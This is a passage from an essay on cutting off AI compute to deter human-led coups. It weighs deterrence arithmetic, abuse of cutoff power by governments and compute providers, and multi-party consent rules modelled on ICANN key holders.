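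Defenders of cutoffs can answer that the power to cut off AI may deter a coup even if nobody uses it. Suppose a plotter would lose as much by failing as he would gain by succeeding, so he will act only if his chance of success is above 50%. He thinks it is 60%. If he then learns that he has a one in four chance of losing his AI at the critical moment, his chance of success falls to 45% (0.6 × 0.75), so he doesn't try, and nobody hears about the coup that was prevented.

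A plotter who wants to remove the risk of being cut off has to recruit people. He might need a senior manager at the cloud company, the engineers who could lock his account, the data center's operators and an official in the host state. If he recruits six people and each has an independent 10% chance of reporting him, he has a 53% chance of keeping the secret (0.9⁶). Cutoffs restore some of the need for human cooperation that AI would otherwise remove. Buying his own disconnected machines instead would take years and attract attention, although many governments buy such machines for innocent reasons.

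This reply works well for a sudden attempt, or for the head of a company who would go to prison if he failed, but much less well for a gradual attempt. Hungary's government could advance, wait for a reaction and retreat slightly if it was strong, so no single step put everything at risk. The 50% threshold doesn't apply to a leader who can stop at any time and keep what he has gained. Deterrence also depends on plotters believing that someone would cut them off, and they have reason to doubt it when providers have hundreds of billions of dollars at stake.

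The objection is right that cutoffs alone can't be relied on to stop a head of government. Courts, elections and a free press must provide most of the restraint. A cutoff could still matter at the end of a gradual seizure, when a leader ignores an election result or a final court ruling and needs his AI systems to keep the state running without the officials who refuse to help him. The moment to act is then clear, and he cannot easily retreat.

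### When the holder of the switch is the danger

A president who could switch off a plotter's AI could also switch off anyone else's, including that of an opposition party, a newspaper or a state government that was challenging him in court. This would give him an advantage even if his own AI were no better than theirs had been. Forethought counts exclusive access to the most capable AI among the main causes of coup risk, and cutting off rivals is one way to get that access.

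In the United States, the Communications Act of 1934 lets a president who proclaims a state or threat of war close or take control of facilities for wire communication. Nobody knows how far courts would let him apply this to cloud computing. The measures against Anthropic in February 2026 were less drastic but still a warning, since a judge found that officials had used security powers to punish the company for its criticism.

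Companies can also abuse the power to cut off compute. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya suggested in November 2026 that if compute became scarcer, SpaceX could cancel its agreements with Anthropic, then offer the same machines at two or three times the price. Anthropic would have almost no choice but to accept. He called this "the kingmaking move", according to IT之家's *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026). Musk replied that the clause also puts SpaceX at risk, because it would lose revenue if compute became plentiful and cheap.

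The sums are large enough to decide which AI companies survive. Anthropic expects to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month from December 2026, so doubling or tripling the price would raise the monthly bill to $6.2 billion or $9.3 billion. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $2.7 billion a month in the first half of the year, although it was growing fast. A compute provider with this much influence over a rival could demand political favours as easily as money.

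### Dividing control of the switch

One safeguard is to make sure people can buy AI from several independent suppliers. A newspaper or opposition party with accounts at three companies could keep working if one of them gave in to pressure to cut it off. But a ruler with several suppliers could also keep using AI after one refused, so the benefit depends on who has the alternatives. Courts, legislatures and journalists need them more than do the armed forces of a leader who already commands everything else.

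Suppliers can also be less independent than they look. Amazon and Microsoft each host both OpenAI and Anthropic, and Amazon and Google own large stakes in Anthropic. All of these companies answer to the same government. Schneier and Sanders support public AI, meaning systems developed under public control for public benefit. This would reduce the companies' power, but a public system run by ministers would give the head of government control of another supplier. It would need a board he could not dismiss and funding he could not stop.

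Another answer is to require more than one party's consent to a cutoff. To compare voting rules, suppose three bodies vote independently on each proposal. Each has an 80% chance of supporting a justified cutoff and a 10% chance of supporting an abusive one. These figures are invented for illustration.

| Consent required | Justified cutoff goes ahead | Abusive cutoff goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 99% | 27% |
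| Two of three | 90% | 3% |
| All three | 51% | 0.1% |

Requiring two of the three bodies to approve a cutoff looks like the best compromise. But if a power seeker controlled one of them, that body would oppose every cutoff aimed at him and support every cutoff aimed at his rivals. The chance of a justified cutoff would fall to 64%, and the chance of an abusive one would rise to 19%. So it matters a great deal who appoints the members. For example, a minister, a regulator chosen by that minister and a company that depends on government contracts would not be three independent parties.

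The internet has a working example of shared technical control. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates domain names, uses a master key to prove that the top level of the system is authentic. Since 2010, its staff have needed physical keys from at least three of seven trusted volunteers, who come from many countries, to use the master key. When the pandemic prevented travel in 2020, some volunteers sent their keys to ICANN. Both sites where ICANN keeps the master key are in the United States, so American police could reach them. Shared control of AI chips would be open to the same pressures, and governments would have far more reason to apply them.

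Getting consent also takes time. A law could let one authority cut off a group immediately, but the order would expire after three days unless a court and a second body confirmed it. Without that confirmation, the June order on Anthropic's models, which kept the public from using Fable 5 for 19 days, would have expired after three. The authority could still abuse this power for three days, and losing AI for that long could decide an election. The law could forbid using the fast procedure against parties, news organisations, courts and legislatures, where a wrongful cutoff would do the most political damage. A plotter might then use one of those bodies as cover, but he would have to involve its members in his plan.

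These voting rules don't stop a president from ordering a company to ignore the result. For the most dangerous government systems, service could instead stop automatically unless a court and a legislative committee renewed it at fixed intervals, so delay would work against the leader. But the army's AI might then fail because the two institutions had quarrelled, and a foreign enemy could try to cause such a quarrel. That seems too risky for air defence, but more reasonable for systems that monitor citizens or give orders to the police.

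Forethought also proposes limiting the leader's control of military AI, so that no single person can direct enough of it to stage a coup. Different officers would control different systems, and each system would obey both the law and its commander. The limit would apply from the day the systems entered service, before anyone had detected a plot. A head of government might resist it as an insult or as a danger in wartime, so a legislature would have to impose it while he still needed its votes.
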